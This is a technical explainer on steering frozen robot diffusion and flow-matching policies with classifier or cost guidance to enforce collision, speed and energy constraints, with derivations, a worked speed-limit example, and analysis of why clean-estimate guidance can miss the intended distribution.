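# Enforcing safety and energy constraints on a frozen diffusion policy by guided sampling

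## What is a diffusion policy, and what does it mean to constrain one without retraining?

A diffusion policy is a neural-network controller for a robot. Given the robot's current camera and joint-sensor readings, it turns random noise into a short sequence of motor commands through a series of small corrections. Diffusion models first became widely known as image generators. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the technique to robot arms, and many of today's large robot models produce their movements this way.

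Such a policy imitates its demonstrators, which is a problem when the robot has to obey a rule that no demonstration reflected. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) gives the example of an arm that has learned to open a drawer and must now do so without touching a wine glass beside the drawer. No demonstration contained a glass, and collecting new demonstrations and retraining the network would be too much work for one glass. The alternative is to leave the network's weights as they are (a "frozen" policy) and change only how the robot draws actions from it.

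### From noise to an action chunk

To train the drawer policy, people steer the arm through the task many times while a computer records observations and commands. The number need not be huge: four of the real-robot tasks of Chi and colleagues took between 90 and 250 demonstrations each. Training then takes a recorded stretch of commands a₀, together with the observation o that preceded it, and spoils the commands with random noise ε:

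aₖ = √ᾱₖ · a₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε

The noise level k runs from 1 to K, and as it increases, ᾱₖ falls from almost 1 (nearly clean commands) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise). The network takes aₖ, o and k as input and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(aₖ, o, k). Training adjusts the weights θ until the average squared error of that estimate is small.

To generate an action, the sampler runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise and repeats one step K times. In the standard form that Wolf, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Robotic Manipulation*, set out, the step is

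aₖ₋₁ = (aₖ − βₖ/√(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε_θ(aₖ, o, k)) / √(1 − βₖ) + σₖ z

where βₖ is the variance of the noise belonging to level k and z is a little fresh noise of size σₖ. In words: subtract part of the predicted noise, rescale, jitter, repeat.

Guidance depends on a relationship between the predicted noise and the "score" of a distribution, which is the gradient of its log density. The score points in the direction in which a small change to the commands raises their probability fastest. The predicted noise is approximately proportional to the score, with the opposite sign: ∇ log pₖ(aₖ | o) ≈ −ε_θ(aₖ, o, k)/√(1 − ᾱₖ). Each denoising step therefore moves the commands slightly, with some noise, towards ones that the demonstrators might have given. An engineer can add a second gradient to each step, for instance one that points away from a glass.

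Because sampling starts from random noise, the same observation can lead to quite different actions. Chi and colleagues showed this with a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can approach it from the left or the right. Their policy chose each side about equally often and kept to one side within each run. This variety is useful for the drawer task because some of the policy's possible reaches may happen to clear the glass.

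Halfway through denoising, though, the sampler holds a half-formed array of numbers, and it makes little sense to ask whether that array hits anything. Most guidance methods ask the question of the clean-action estimate instead. Solving the first equation for a₀, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives

â₀ = (aₖ − √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε_θ(aₖ, o, k)) / √ᾱₖ

The guess that minimizes squared error is an average, so a well-trained network outputs the average of all the noise that could have produced aₖ. The estimate â₀ is therefore the average of all the finished actions that the half-denoised sample could still become. If half of the possible reaches pass ten centimetres to the left of the glass and half pass ten centimetres to the right, the estimate runs straight through the glass, as Bhattacharya and colleagues point out, although the policy would hardly ever produce such a reach.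 The estimate becomes more reliable late in the process, when the sample has settled on one side.

Flow matching also generates actions from noise, but the network learns a velocity, the direction from a noise sample to a demonstrated action along the straight line between them. The sampler follows this velocity from noise to action, with no noise schedule to tune. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) classes flow matching as a variant of diffusion, and the name "diffusion policy" can cover both. According to *ActionCache* (2026), flow matching is especially common in recent vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction as input.

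The final output is an action chunk, a sequence of the next several commands. The robot executes only part of the chunk, then takes a new observation and generates another. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps before replanning worked best on most of their tasks. With fewer steps, the robot can switch back and forth between two ways of doing the task, and with more, it reacts too late. The π0 model of Black and colleagues generates 50 commands at a time. Robots that take 50 commands a second execute 25 of them, or half a second of motion, before the model computes the next chunk. On slower arms the interval is 0.8 seconds. If someone nudges the glass during that interval, the robot keeps following the commands it already has, and the policy cannot respond until the next chunk.

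The need for speed also limits the number of denoising steps. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used only 10 steps on the real robot, which took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. π0 also uses 10. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a policy with 552 billion parameters, uses four, so a method that steers at every denoising step can adjust the sample only four times. On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, ScaleVLA executes eight commands from each chunk of 16.

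### What it means to constrain a frozen policy

Giving a policy cameras does not ensure that it will avoid an obstacle such as the glass. In *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026) placed a moving obstacle in the usual path of a simulated arm controlled by π0.5, a successor of π0. The arm broke the constraint in 96% of 50 trials when the obstacle was absent from the camera images, and in 86% when it was visible. The sampler therefore has to get the constraint in another way, such as from a set of boxes around obstacles that a separate vision system computes from a depth camera.

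The constraint defines a safe set C, the set of all actions that satisfy it. Bhattacharya and colleagues then state the aim precisely. The robot should draw its actions from the policy's own distribution with the unsafe part cut away,

p(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · 1_C(a)

where π is the frozen policy's distribution and 1_C(a) equals 1 if a lies in C and 0 otherwise. Reaches that would hit the glass disappear, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. This asks for two things at once, that the action be safe and that it remain plausible under the policy. The second is easy to lose. Shoving the arm sideways clears the glass, but the gripper may then miss the drawer handle, and the policy's distribution is the only place where knowledge of the handle is stored.

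The formula also shows a limit of this approach. If every reach the policy can produce passes through the spot where the glass now stands, removing the unsafe reaches leaves nothing useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit and say that such cases need a separate fail-safe, which for a robot arm might mean stopping and calling a person.

"Constraint" can mean at least three different things. An instantaneous limit must hold at every time step. For example, the arm must never touch the glass, and no joint may exceed its rated speed. A budget caps a quantity summed or averaged over a whole episode, such as the energy the motors use to open the drawer. A soft preference has no fixed threshold. For example, while the arm carries a full cup, the less the gripper tilts from vertical, the better.

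*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the formal versions. Here c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and ξ is the permitted amount. In its strict form, a limit at every instant requires c(s, a) ≤ ξ at every time step with probability 1. A budget, leaving aside the discounting of later costs, requires Σ c(s, a) ≤ ξ over the episode, either in expectation or in every single episode. A drawer policy with a budget of 100 joules meets it in expectation if it uses 50 joules on half of its runs and 150 on the other half, but a robot with a nearly empty battery needs every run to stay within budget.

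Budgets are also hard to enforce one action chunk at a time. A one-second chunk is enough to check for a collision within that second, if the arm follows its commands closely, but not to tell whether the episode will stay under 100 joules. For that, the sampler needs a running total of the energy used and a forecast of how much the rest of the task will use.

Avoiding the glass is a hard constraint, which the robot either meets or breaks. A yes-or-no condition has no slope, so a gradient-based method has to replace it with a smooth cost, such as one that rises as the arm nears the glass. Whether a requirement is hard or soft is often the engineer's decision. For example, Bhattacharya and colleagues treat an upright gripper as a preference, whereas *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a tilt of more than 15° in a carried object as a violation, along with contact forces above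 200 newtons and joint torques above 87 newton-metres.

"Energy" has more than one meaning in this literature. Physical energy is the work the motors do or the charge they draw from the battery. In statistics, an "energy function" is the E in p(a | o) = exp(−E(a, o))/Z(o), the probability of action a given observation o, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This E has no unit, and a low value means only that the action is typical of the demonstrations. If the demonstrators yanked the drawer open, yanking has a low E even though it draws a lot of power. Robotics papers also use "energy function" for any cost that a sampler tries to lower, including the distance-based cost that keeps an arm away from a glass. Steering by an energy function saves electricity only if the function includes a term for electricity use.

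### Where to intervene, and how to score the result

With the weights fixed, there are four places at which to enforce a constraint:

- During denoising, gradient guidance adds the gradient of a classifier or a cost function to each step, so that the reach bends away from the glass while it is still forming.
- Projection moves an action or a whole trajectory to the nearest point of the safe set, either after every denoising step or once at the end.
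- Choosing among samples means generating several chunks from different noise and executing the one that a checker rates best, as in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), which uses five candidates.
- On the finished action, an output filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the constraint, as in *VLSA* (2025), whose filter relies on a control barrier function (a function that is non-negative on the safe set, with a condition on its rate of change that keeps the robot inside).

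These categories overlap. A single projection at the end of sampling has much the same effect as an output filter. Chen and colleagues search for a good starting noise, which seems closest to choosing among samples, because the robot still executes an unedited output of the policy.

Comparing these methods requires two measures. The violation rate is the share of trials in which the robot breaks the constraint at least once. The safe success rate is the share in which it completes the task without breaking the constraint. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both from two yes-or-no records per trial, where Sᵢ = 1 if trial i reached the goal and Vᵢ = 1 if it contained a violation. Over N trials, the violation rate is (1/N) Σ Vᵢ and the safe success rate is (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

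A robot that stands still next to the drawer has a violation rate of zero, but also a safe success rate of zero. Bhattacharya and colleagues saw something similar when they had a simulated arm fetch a cube from a shelf with obstacles that were absent in training. Of the seven constrained samplers they compared, gradient guidance had the lowest collision rate, 0.7% (one collision in 150 tasks), but it ranked sixth in safe completion, at only 32% of tasks. In many of the other trials, the arm had moved away from both the obstacles and the cube.

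Plain task success misleads in the opposite direction. Fan and colleagues tested fifteen policies that each completed more than 90% of a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and found that every policy broke some safety limit in 18 to 28% of episodes. The safe success rate corrects for this, but it cannot replace the violation rate because it lumps all failures together. Two drawer policies may both score 60% even if one stops short in the remaining trials and the other smashes the glass. Neither rate measures how bad a violation was, so with a limit of 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons counts the same as one of 500.

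Papers also define success differently. Chen and colleagues count any trial with a violation as a failure, so their "success rate" is a safe success rate. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) also reports the safe success rate as its main measure. *VLSA* reports collision avoidance and task success separately, and these two rates do not show how often both happened in the same trial. If a robot avoids collisions in 80% of trials and completes the task in 80%, its safe success rate could be anything from 60% to 80%.

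## How does a classifier or a cost function steer the sampling?

Gradient guidance comes from image generation. Earlier work had shown that a classifier's gradient could steer a trained diffusion model, and Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, made this work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To generate a corgi with a model trained without labels, they used a separate classifier. At each denoising step, they computed how to change the pixels to raise the classifier's probability of "corgi", then moved the partly denoised image slightly in that direction. They called this classifier guidance.

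A year later, *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to planning. Its model, Diffuser, denoises a whole plan at once, as an array whose columns each hold the robot's predicted state and action at one time step. A separate network predicts how much reward the plan will earn, and its gradient steers the plan towards higher reward during denoising. Because Diffuser itself contains no reward, Janner and colleagues could use one trained model for three block-stacking tasks and change only the guide function. In two of the tasks, part of that function steered the plan towards contact between the arm and a block during the first 64 time steps.

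A penalty for coming near the wine glass would work the same way. Diffuser makes this easier because its plans include predicted states, which give the guide the arm's expected position. Many diffusion policies output only commands, so a cost on the arm's position also requires a model to predict where those commands will move the arm.

### From Bayes' rule to a guided step

Suppose a classifier gives the probability p(C | a, o) that action a, taken at observation o, lies in the safe set C. Bayes' rule then turns the policy's distribution π into the distribution of its safe actions:

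p(a | o, C) = π(a | o) · p(C | a, o) / p(C | o)

If the classifier is always right and certain, p(C | a, o) is 1 for safe actions and 0 for unsafe ones, and the formula gives the policy's distribution restricted to safe actions.

The rule holds for a noisy sample aₖ too, where p(C | aₖ, o) is the probability that the finished action behind aₖ is safe. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to aₖ then removes p(C | o), which does not depend on aₖ:

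∇ log pₖ(aₖ | o, C) = ∇ log pₖ(aₖ | o) + ∇ log p(C | aₖ, o)

The score of the action distribution, conditioned on meeting the constraint, is the policy's score plus the gradient of the classifier's log probability at the noisy sample. The frozen network provides the first term and the classifier provides the second, so the policy's weights can stay unchanged.

A yes-or-no condition on finished reaches has no useful gradient, but noise makes the outcome of a half-denoised reach uncertain. The reach's probability of being safe therefore changes gradually as the sample changes, and the gradient of that probability points towards reaches that are more likely to miss the glass.

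In terms of the predicted noise, which is the score times −√(1 − ᾱₖ), the guided sampler replaces ε_θ with

ε̂ = ε_θ(aₖ, o, k) − √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ∇ log p(C | aₖ, o)

For samplers that add fresh noise at every step, Dhariwal and Nichol derived an equivalent rule that shifts the mean of the next sample by the gradient times the variance of the step. They assume that the classifier's log probability changes linearly within each step, which is reasonable when the steps are many and small. They mostly used 250 steps on ImageNet, and the assumption is less reasonable for a robot policy that takes only ten.

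### Tilting the policy by a cost

Often there is no classifier, but an engineer can write down a formula, such as one for how close the arm comes to the glass. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a target distribution of the form

p_λ(a | o) = π(a | o) · exp(−λL(a)) / Z(o)

where L is the cost, λ is the guidance scale and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted distribution. If two actions are equally likely under the policy and one costs 1/λ more, that one becomes e ≈ 2.7 times less likely than the other.

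The tilted distribution is also the best compromise between lowering the cost and staying close to the policy, in that it minimises the average cost plus 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A larger λ gives departures from the demonstrated behaviour less weight relative to the cost.

For finished actions, the score of the tilted distribution is simply ∇ log π − λ∇L. During sampling, though, the actions are noisy, and L applies to finished ones. To find the right term, add up the contributions of all finished actions a₀ that could lie behind aₖ (leaving out o for brevity):

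p_λ(aₖ) = (1/Z) ∫ q(aₖ | a₀) π(a₀) exp(−λL(a₀)) da₀

Here q(aₖ | a₀) is the probability that the noising process turns a₀ into aₖ. By Bayes' rule, q(aₖ | a₀) π(a₀) equals πₖ(aₖ) π(a₀ | aₖ). The factor πₖ(aₖ) does not depend on a₀, so it moves out of the integral, and what remains inside is an average:

∇ log p_λ(aₖ) = ∇ log πₖ(aₖ) + ∇ log E[exp(−λL(a₀)) | aₖ]

Lu and colleagues proved this result, which also covers the classifier. Replacing exp(−λL(a₀)) with a factor of 1 for safe actions and 0 for unsafe ones turns the average into p(C | aₖ) and gives the formula from Bayes' rule again. At the highest noise level, aₖ carries almost no information about a₀, so the average is nearly constant and the exact guidance term is nearly zero, but the term grows as the noise is removed.

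Computing the average would mean generating many finished actions from every half-denoised sample, which is too slow for a robot. The usual shortcut is to evaluate the cost once, at the clean-action estimate â₀, and use −λ∇L(â₀). This uses the cost of one average reach instead of an average over possible reaches, and the result can be badly wrong when the possible reaches pass on both sides of the glass.

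### The sampling loop

With a diffusion sampler, one decision of the guided policy goes as follows:

1. Read the observation o, draw a_K from standard normal noise and set k = K.
2. Run the frozen network to get ε_θ(aₖ, o, k).
3. Compute the guidance gradient g. With a classifier, g = ∇ log p(C | aₖ, o). With a cost, first compute â₀ from the predicted noise, then set g = −∇L(â₀).
4. Set ε̂ = ε_θ − λ√(1 − ᾱₖ) · g.
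5. Take the ordinary denoising step with ε̂ in place of ε_θ, and lower k by one.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until k = 0. Execute the first part of the chunk, then start again from a new observation.

According to Wolf and colleagues, most work on robotic manipulation uses a sampler called DDIM for step 5. DDIM estimates the clean action from ε̂, then mixes that estimate with ε̂ at the next lower noise level. It adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise, the observation and the guidance together determine the action.

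A flow needs a few changes. Let t run from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished action), and let xₜ be the sample at time t:

1. Draw x₀ from standard normal noise.
2. Run the frozen network to get the velocity v.
3. Extrapolate along the velocity to the clean-action estimate, x̂₁ = xₜ + (1 − t)v.
4. Compute g, either as −∇L(x̂₁) or from a classifier applied to xₜ.
5. Set v̂ = v + λwₜg, where wₜ = (1 − t)/t.
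6. Move the sample to xₜ + δv̂ and raise t by δ (0.1 if there are ten steps). Repeat steps 2 to 6 until t = 1.

The factor wₜ converts a change in the score into a change in the velocity. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*, showed that the familiar diffusion methods are special cases of a more general rule for flows, which also covers non-Gaussian noise. Because (1 − t)/t is infinite at the start, engineers have to limit it. When steering the π0 model, Han and Niranjani (2026), in *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, limit the factor to 20 and each push to 20% of the policy's own velocity. Capping the push keeps the action close to what the policy would have done anyway, but a safety constraint may need a larger push than the cap allows to clear the glass.

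Guiding a flow can also give its network samples unlike any from its training, a problem that *Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* (Clémente, Brunswic and colleagues, 2026) traces to the geometry of the step. Each unguided step amounts to mixing two estimates, one of the noise the sample came from and one of the action it is heading for. If the sampler shifts the estimated action and then steps towards it as usual, it implicitly shifts the estimated noise the opposite way by t/(1 − t) times as much, which is nine times as much at t = 0.9. Clémente and colleagues instead leave the noise estimate alone or shift it in the same direction as the action, which requires no extra runs of the network. On a simulated arm with an obstacle in its way, success rose from 36% with ordinary guidance to as much as 81%.

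### Where the gradient comes from

A classifier for guidance has to work on noisy actions. One trained only on finished actions would be unreliable for most of the sampling process, because partly noisy chunks differ too much from its training data. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on images with the same noise that the diffusion model had seen. For a robot, training such a classifier requires labeled action chunks and a network that takes the noise level as an input. Guidance then adds one forward and one backward pass through the classifier to each sampling step, which is little extra computation if the classifier is small.

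Han and Niranjani used a classifier with 0.8 million weights to adapt π0, which has 3 billion, to a robot with different dynamics, such as a slower controller or a weaker wrist. The same method applies to enforcing a safety limit, though that was not their aim. They ran π0 on the altered robot for about 23 episodes on each of four calibration tasks in one set of pick-and-place tasks. They kept the chunks from successful episodes and trained the classifier to distinguish them, with noise added, from chunks that had succeeded on the original robot. Guiding π0 with the classifier's gradient raised average success from 72% to 80% over a range of controller changes. The method required no demonstrations, but a person or an automated check had to judge whether each episode had succeeded.

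Labels for whole episodes don't identify which chunk caused a failure. *PPGuide* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2026) therefore first trains a network to predict from all the chunks of an episode whether it succeeded. In the process, the network learns to weight some chunks more heavily than others. *PPGuide* labels the heavily weighted chunks "success-relevant" or "failure-relevant", depending on how the episode ended, and labels the rest, which outnumber them by more than ten to one, as irrelevant. It then trains a small classifier to predict these three labels and uses the classifier's gradient to steer the sampling.

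Wang and colleagues steer the sampling more strongly away from failure than towards success, because a chunk that matters for success, such as the final grasp, is the right action only at one moment. They found that guiding every other denoising step works almost as well as guiding every step. Their episodes came from versions of the policy saved at different stages of training, which someone who downloads only the finished policy will not have.

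If the label is "broke the safety limit", the training data must include violations, so someone has to let the arm collide with things, probably in a simulator. Clémente and colleagues estimate that covering the goals and obstacle layouts of even a simple workspace takes more than 500,000 samples.

Guided sampling may also produce actions that the classifier wrongly rates as safe. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that guided sampling resembles an adversarial attack, which uses a classifier's gradient to find inputs that it misclassifies. The score from the classifier that steered an action is therefore poor evidence that the action is safe, and a separate collision check is better evidence.

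The alternative in that paper needs no classifier, but it requires training the generator both with and without the condition, so it does not suit a frozen policy and a constraint that nobody had foreseen. For this reason, *DiMSam* (Fang, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) uses classifier guidance to combine an already trained diffusion model of pushing motions with new requirements, such as that a microwave door must end up closed.

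A cost written for finished actions needs no labels. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) showed that off-the-shelf networks and loss functions can guide an image sampler if they are applied to the denoised estimate instead of the noisy sample. Clémente and colleagues do the same for a robot arm. Their cost uses a signed distance field, a function that gives the distance from any point to the nearest obstacle surface and is negative inside the obstacle. They apply this cost to the policy's current estimate of the next 24 joint positions. When the glass moves, only the distance field changes, and no training is needed. The method requires the glass's position and a cost with a useful gradient.

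The engineer also has to choose how far back to trace the gradient. The loops above stop at the clean-action estimate and add ∇L(â₀) directly to the step. Tracing the gradient back to the noisy sample accounts for how a change in that sample would change the estimate, and hence the cost, but it takes more computation because it requires a backward pass through the whole policy network at every step. This can take too long for a policy with billions of weights.

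Tracing the gradient through the network has a benefit, though. With Gaussian noise, it multiplies the push by a matrix proportional to the covariance of the finished actions that are still possible. Suppose that every remaining reach ends at the drawer handle and that the reaches differ only in the middle. The push then bends the middle and leaves the end alone, whereas guidance that skips the network moves any part of the reach where the cost has a gradient. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on nine simulated locomotion datasets, with scores scaled so that 100 matches an expert. Guidance through the network averaged 77.7 against 68.4 for guidance that skips it with one kind of flow, and 75.8 against 69.2 with another. These scores measure reward, not safety, but they suggest that skipping the network makes guidance less effective.

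Lu and colleagues combine a written cost with a trained network. They compute the cost of each action in a batch of clean actions, add noise, and train a network to predict from the noisy versions which actions have low cost. The labels come from the cost formula, so no one has to label actions by hand. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the network's gradient is exactly the guidance term derived above. But every new cost requires retraining the network, and strictly speaking so does every new value of λ, because λ is inside the average.

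"Without retraining" therefore means only that the policy is not retrained. A hand-written cost function evaluated at the clean-action estimate comes closest to needing no training. A classifier usually needs new data, new labels and a new network for each new kind of constraint, although that network is far smaller than the policy.

### The guidance scale and a worked speed limit

In theory, Bayes' rule sets the scale of the classifier's gradient to 1, but Dhariwal and Nichol found this too weak. With a generator trained without labels, the classifier gave the finished images around a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. Multiplying the gradient by a larger λ raised these probabilities to nearly 100% and produced recognizable images.

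Setting the guidance scale to λ amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power λ. If the classifier gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.8 at λ = 1 and by about 357 at λ = 10. A larger scale also reduces variety. When Dhariwal and Nichol raised the scale from 1 to 10, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall (the share of real images that the generator's range covers) fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

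No value of λ suits every problem. With a written cost, the right λ also depends on the units, so measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres changes it a hundredfold. Janner and colleagues used 0.1 for most tasks but 0.0001 for one with a simulated hopping robot. Han and Niranjani tried 1, 2 and 4 and kept whichever did best on the calibration tasks. Tuning λ takes trial runs even when the cost needs no training data.

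A small example shows what λ buys. Suppose a policy moves the gripper towards the drawer at a speed v that varies from one decision to the next, with a normal distribution of mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2 metres per second. The limit is 1.2 m/s. That is one standard deviation above the mean, so the unguided policy breaks it in 15.9% of decisions. Take the speed itself as the cost, L(v) = v. The tilted density is then proportional to

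exp(−(v − 1)²/0.08) · exp(−λv)

Completing the square turns this into a constant times

exp(−(v − (1 − 0.04λ))²/0.08)

This is the same bell curve with its mean lowered by 0.04λ. At λ = 5 the mean is 0.8 m/s, two standard deviations below the limit, and violations fall to 2.3%. At λ = 10 the mean is 0.6 m/s, three standard deviations below the limit, and violations fall to 0.13%.

Applying Bayes' rule with a perfect classifier conditions on the limit, which cuts the curve off at 1.2 m/s and rescales the rest. This eliminates violations and gives a mean of about 0.94 m/s. The table also includes a cost that penalizes only speed above a threshold.

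| Sampling | Violations | Mean speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided policy | 15.9% | 1.00 |
| Cost = speed, λ = 5 | 2.3% | 0.80 |
| Cost = speed, λ = 10 | 0.13% | 0.60 |
| Cost = excess over 1.2, λ = 10 | 8.1% | 0.97 |
| Cost = excess over 1.2, λ = 100 | 1.3% | 0.95 |
| Cost = excess over 1.1, λ = 100 | under 0.0001% | 0.90 |
| Conditioning on the limit | 0% | 0.94 |

A finite guidance scale lowers the risk of a violation without eliminating it, and it also reduces performance. With speed as the cost, raising λ to 25 lowers the mean to zero, so half of the decisions move the gripper backwards, and about one decision in a billion still breaks the limit. The risk also grows with the number of decisions. Over an episode of 100 independent decisions, a violation rate of 0.13% per decision gives a 13% chance of at least one violation, and a rate of 2.3% gives a 90% chance.

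The robot's loss of performance depends heavily on the cost function. Penalizing speed itself slows down decisions that were already safe. Penalizing only the excess over the 1.2 m/s limit doesn't change those decisions, but the penalty just above the limit is then almost zero, and some violations remain even at λ = 100. Starting the penalty at 1.1 m/s adds a safety margin and gives by far the best result of the finite scales, but it lowers average speed by 10%.

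All these figures assume that the sampler reaches the tilted distribution exactly. When the cost is the speed itself, taking the gradient through the clean-action estimate achieves this, apart from the error of using finite steps, because the policy's distribution is normal and the cost is linear. This exactness doesn't hold for a cost with a kink at 1.1 m/s, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. With λ = 100, a sampler that takes only ten steps can easily push too late or too far.

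## Why do guided samples miss the distribution that guidance aims at?

Guidance was exact in the speed-limit example because the distribution was bell-shaped and the cost was linear. Neither condition holds when the arm reaches past the wine glass, because the arm can go round either side, and the cost is zero until the arm comes near the glass, then rises steeply. In such cases, the usual form of cost guidance samples from the wrong distribution, even with a perfectly trained policy and a correct cost function.

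### Averaging the actions instead of their costs

The exact guidance term derived above is the gradient of

log E[exp(−λL(a₀)) | aₖ]

whereas the usual shortcut uses only L(â₀), the cost of the clean-action estimate. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the shortcut does not in general give the tilted distribution.

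When λ is small, the logarithm above is close to −λE[L(a₀) | aₖ], so exact guidance then amounts to lowering the average cost of the possible actions. The shortcut lowers the cost of the average action instead. In an appendix, Bhattacharya and colleagues derive how far apart these two costs are. Write each possible action as â₀ + d, where the deviation d averages to zero, and expand the cost around â₀:

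L(â₀ + d) ≈ L(â₀) + ∇L(â₀) · d + ½ dᵀHd

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the cost curves. Averaging over d removes the middle term and leaves

E[L(a₀) | aₖ] − L(â₀) ≈ ½⟨H, Cov(a₀ | aₖ)⟩

The covariance describes how widely the possible finished actions spread around their average, and the brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. If the action is a single number, the gap is half the curvature of the cost times the variance of the action. The error in the cost gradient, which guidance uses, also grows with curvature and spread.

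The spread is widest early in denoising. For reaches that pass ten centimetres to either side of the glass, the standard deviation starts at ten centimetres and falls to almost zero once the side is determined. By then, a small push can no longer move the reach to the other side.

The curvature is greatest for sharp constraints. A penalty that rises to its full height over one centimetre has about 100 times the curvature of one that rises to the same height over ten centimetres. A hard constraint is the limiting case, with infinite curvature at the boundary. The engineer must therefore choose between a gentle penalty, which tolerates some contact, and a sharp one, whose gradient is unreliable. A sharp penalty also slows sampling. Shen, Jiang and colleagues show in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that a less smooth guidance function needs more sampling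 steps for the same accuracy, and many robot policies take only ten.

Computing the cost at the noisy sample instead does not solve the problem. *Integration Matters* (2026) reports that earlier work found sampling to be more stable with gradients taken at the denoised estimate than at the noisy sample.

### Two safe routes with an obstacle between them

Suppose an action a is a single number, and the finished action is −1 (pass on the left) or +1 (pass on the right) with equal probability. The obstacle covers |a| < 0.5, so both routes are safe. Let the cost be L(a) = 1 − 4a² inside the obstacle and zero outside.

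For this policy, the clean-action estimate has a simple formula:

â₀ = tanh(√ᾱₖ · aₖ / (1 − ᾱₖ))

The estimate runs from −1 to +1 and equals zero when aₖ is zero. At zero, it lies in the centre of the obstacle and has the highest possible cost, 1, although every action the policy can still produce has zero cost. Because the cost is symmetric, its slope at the centre is zero. The shortcut therefore detects a collision that cannot happen and gives no direction in which to avoid it.

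The formula for the gap gives ½ × (−8) × 1 = −4, while the true gap is 0 − 1 = −1. The formula's value has the right sign but is four times too large, because the expansion ignores the edge of the obstacle, where the cost stops falling. For sharp costs, one can treat the formula as a warning that the estimate is unreliable, but not as a correction to subtract.

Exact guidance would have no effect here. L is zero for both outcomes, so the average of exp(−λL) is 1 for every aₖ, its logarithm is 0, and the tilted distribution is the policy's own. The shortcut instead pushes outwards whenever the estimate lies inside the obstacle but off centre. This does little harm, because the sample was about to move to one side anyway.

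If the obstacle shifts slightly to cover −0.3 to 0.7, both routes are still safe and exact guidance is still zero. But a sample that could still take either route, with its estimate at 0, is now left of the obstacle's centre. The shortcut pushes it left, so the policy takes the left route more often than it would under the tilted distribution.

A blocked route is more dangerous. Suppose the obstacle covers everything above 0.5, so that only the left route is safe, and the cost is zero up to that point. Half of the possible outcomes are collisions, so exact guidance pushes left from the first step, though weakly at first. The shortcut does nothing until the estimate passes 0.5. The estimate is the probability of the right route minus that of the left, so by then the sample has a 75% chance of colliding. Guidance that starts this late has to redirect a sample that is already likely to go right,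 with fewer steps left in which to do it.

The same averaging also fails for a real arm design. An arm with seven joints can usually reach the same hand position with many different joint angles, for example with the elbow up or swung to the side. Bhattacharya and colleagues give two such configurations whose hand positions differ by only 0.02 millimetres. Averaging their joint angles gives a third configuration, which puts the hand 31 centimetres from the target. If the sampler is equally likely to end at either of the two, the shortcut computes its gradient at this third configuration. Changing λ doesn't help, because it changes only the size of the push.

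Bhattacharya and colleagues also describe both configurations as meeting a target for the hand's orientation, but they report that the two orientations differ by 75°, so at most one can be close to the target. This doesn't affect the error in position. They found the pair by solving for joint angles that reach a chosen point, so the pair shows that the failure is possible but not how often a policy fails this way. Their trials with an orientation preference suggest that the failure matters. The best guidance strength raised success only from 2.2% to 6.7%, while the share of runs in which the hand reached its target fell from 98.9% to 7.8%.

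### Classifiers on very noisy samples

A classifier trained on noisy actions avoids the averaging error in principle. Its labels come from finished actions, so with the standard training loss and enough data, it learns the true probability that aₖ will end up safe. But a very noisy sample contains almost no evidence about the finished action.

In the two-route policy with its right side blocked, very noisy samples carry little information about the route. When ᾱₖ is 0.01, noise accounts for 99% of the sample's variance, and even the best possible classifier tells the safe route from the blocked one with only 54% accuracy. Its accuracy rises to 84% at ᾱₖ = 0.5 and 99.9% at ᾱₖ = 0.9. The correct gradient is therefore small at the noisiest levels, and a network needs many examples to learn it. With labels from only a few dozen episodes, much of the gradient it learns there is probably error,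 which the guidance scale then multiplies.

A classifier trained only on clean data and applied to the clean-action estimate has a different drawback. Its gradient can point to tiny changes that lower the loss without producing the intended result, because the classifier lacks the smoothing that training with noise provides. Shen and colleagues prove that training with noise limits how much small changes to the input can change the classifier's output, and that the limit tightens as the noise grows. When they used a classifier trained on clean photographs to steer an image generator towards an "indigo bird", one failed image contained no such bird, yet the classifier's loss was about as low as for real photographs of one.

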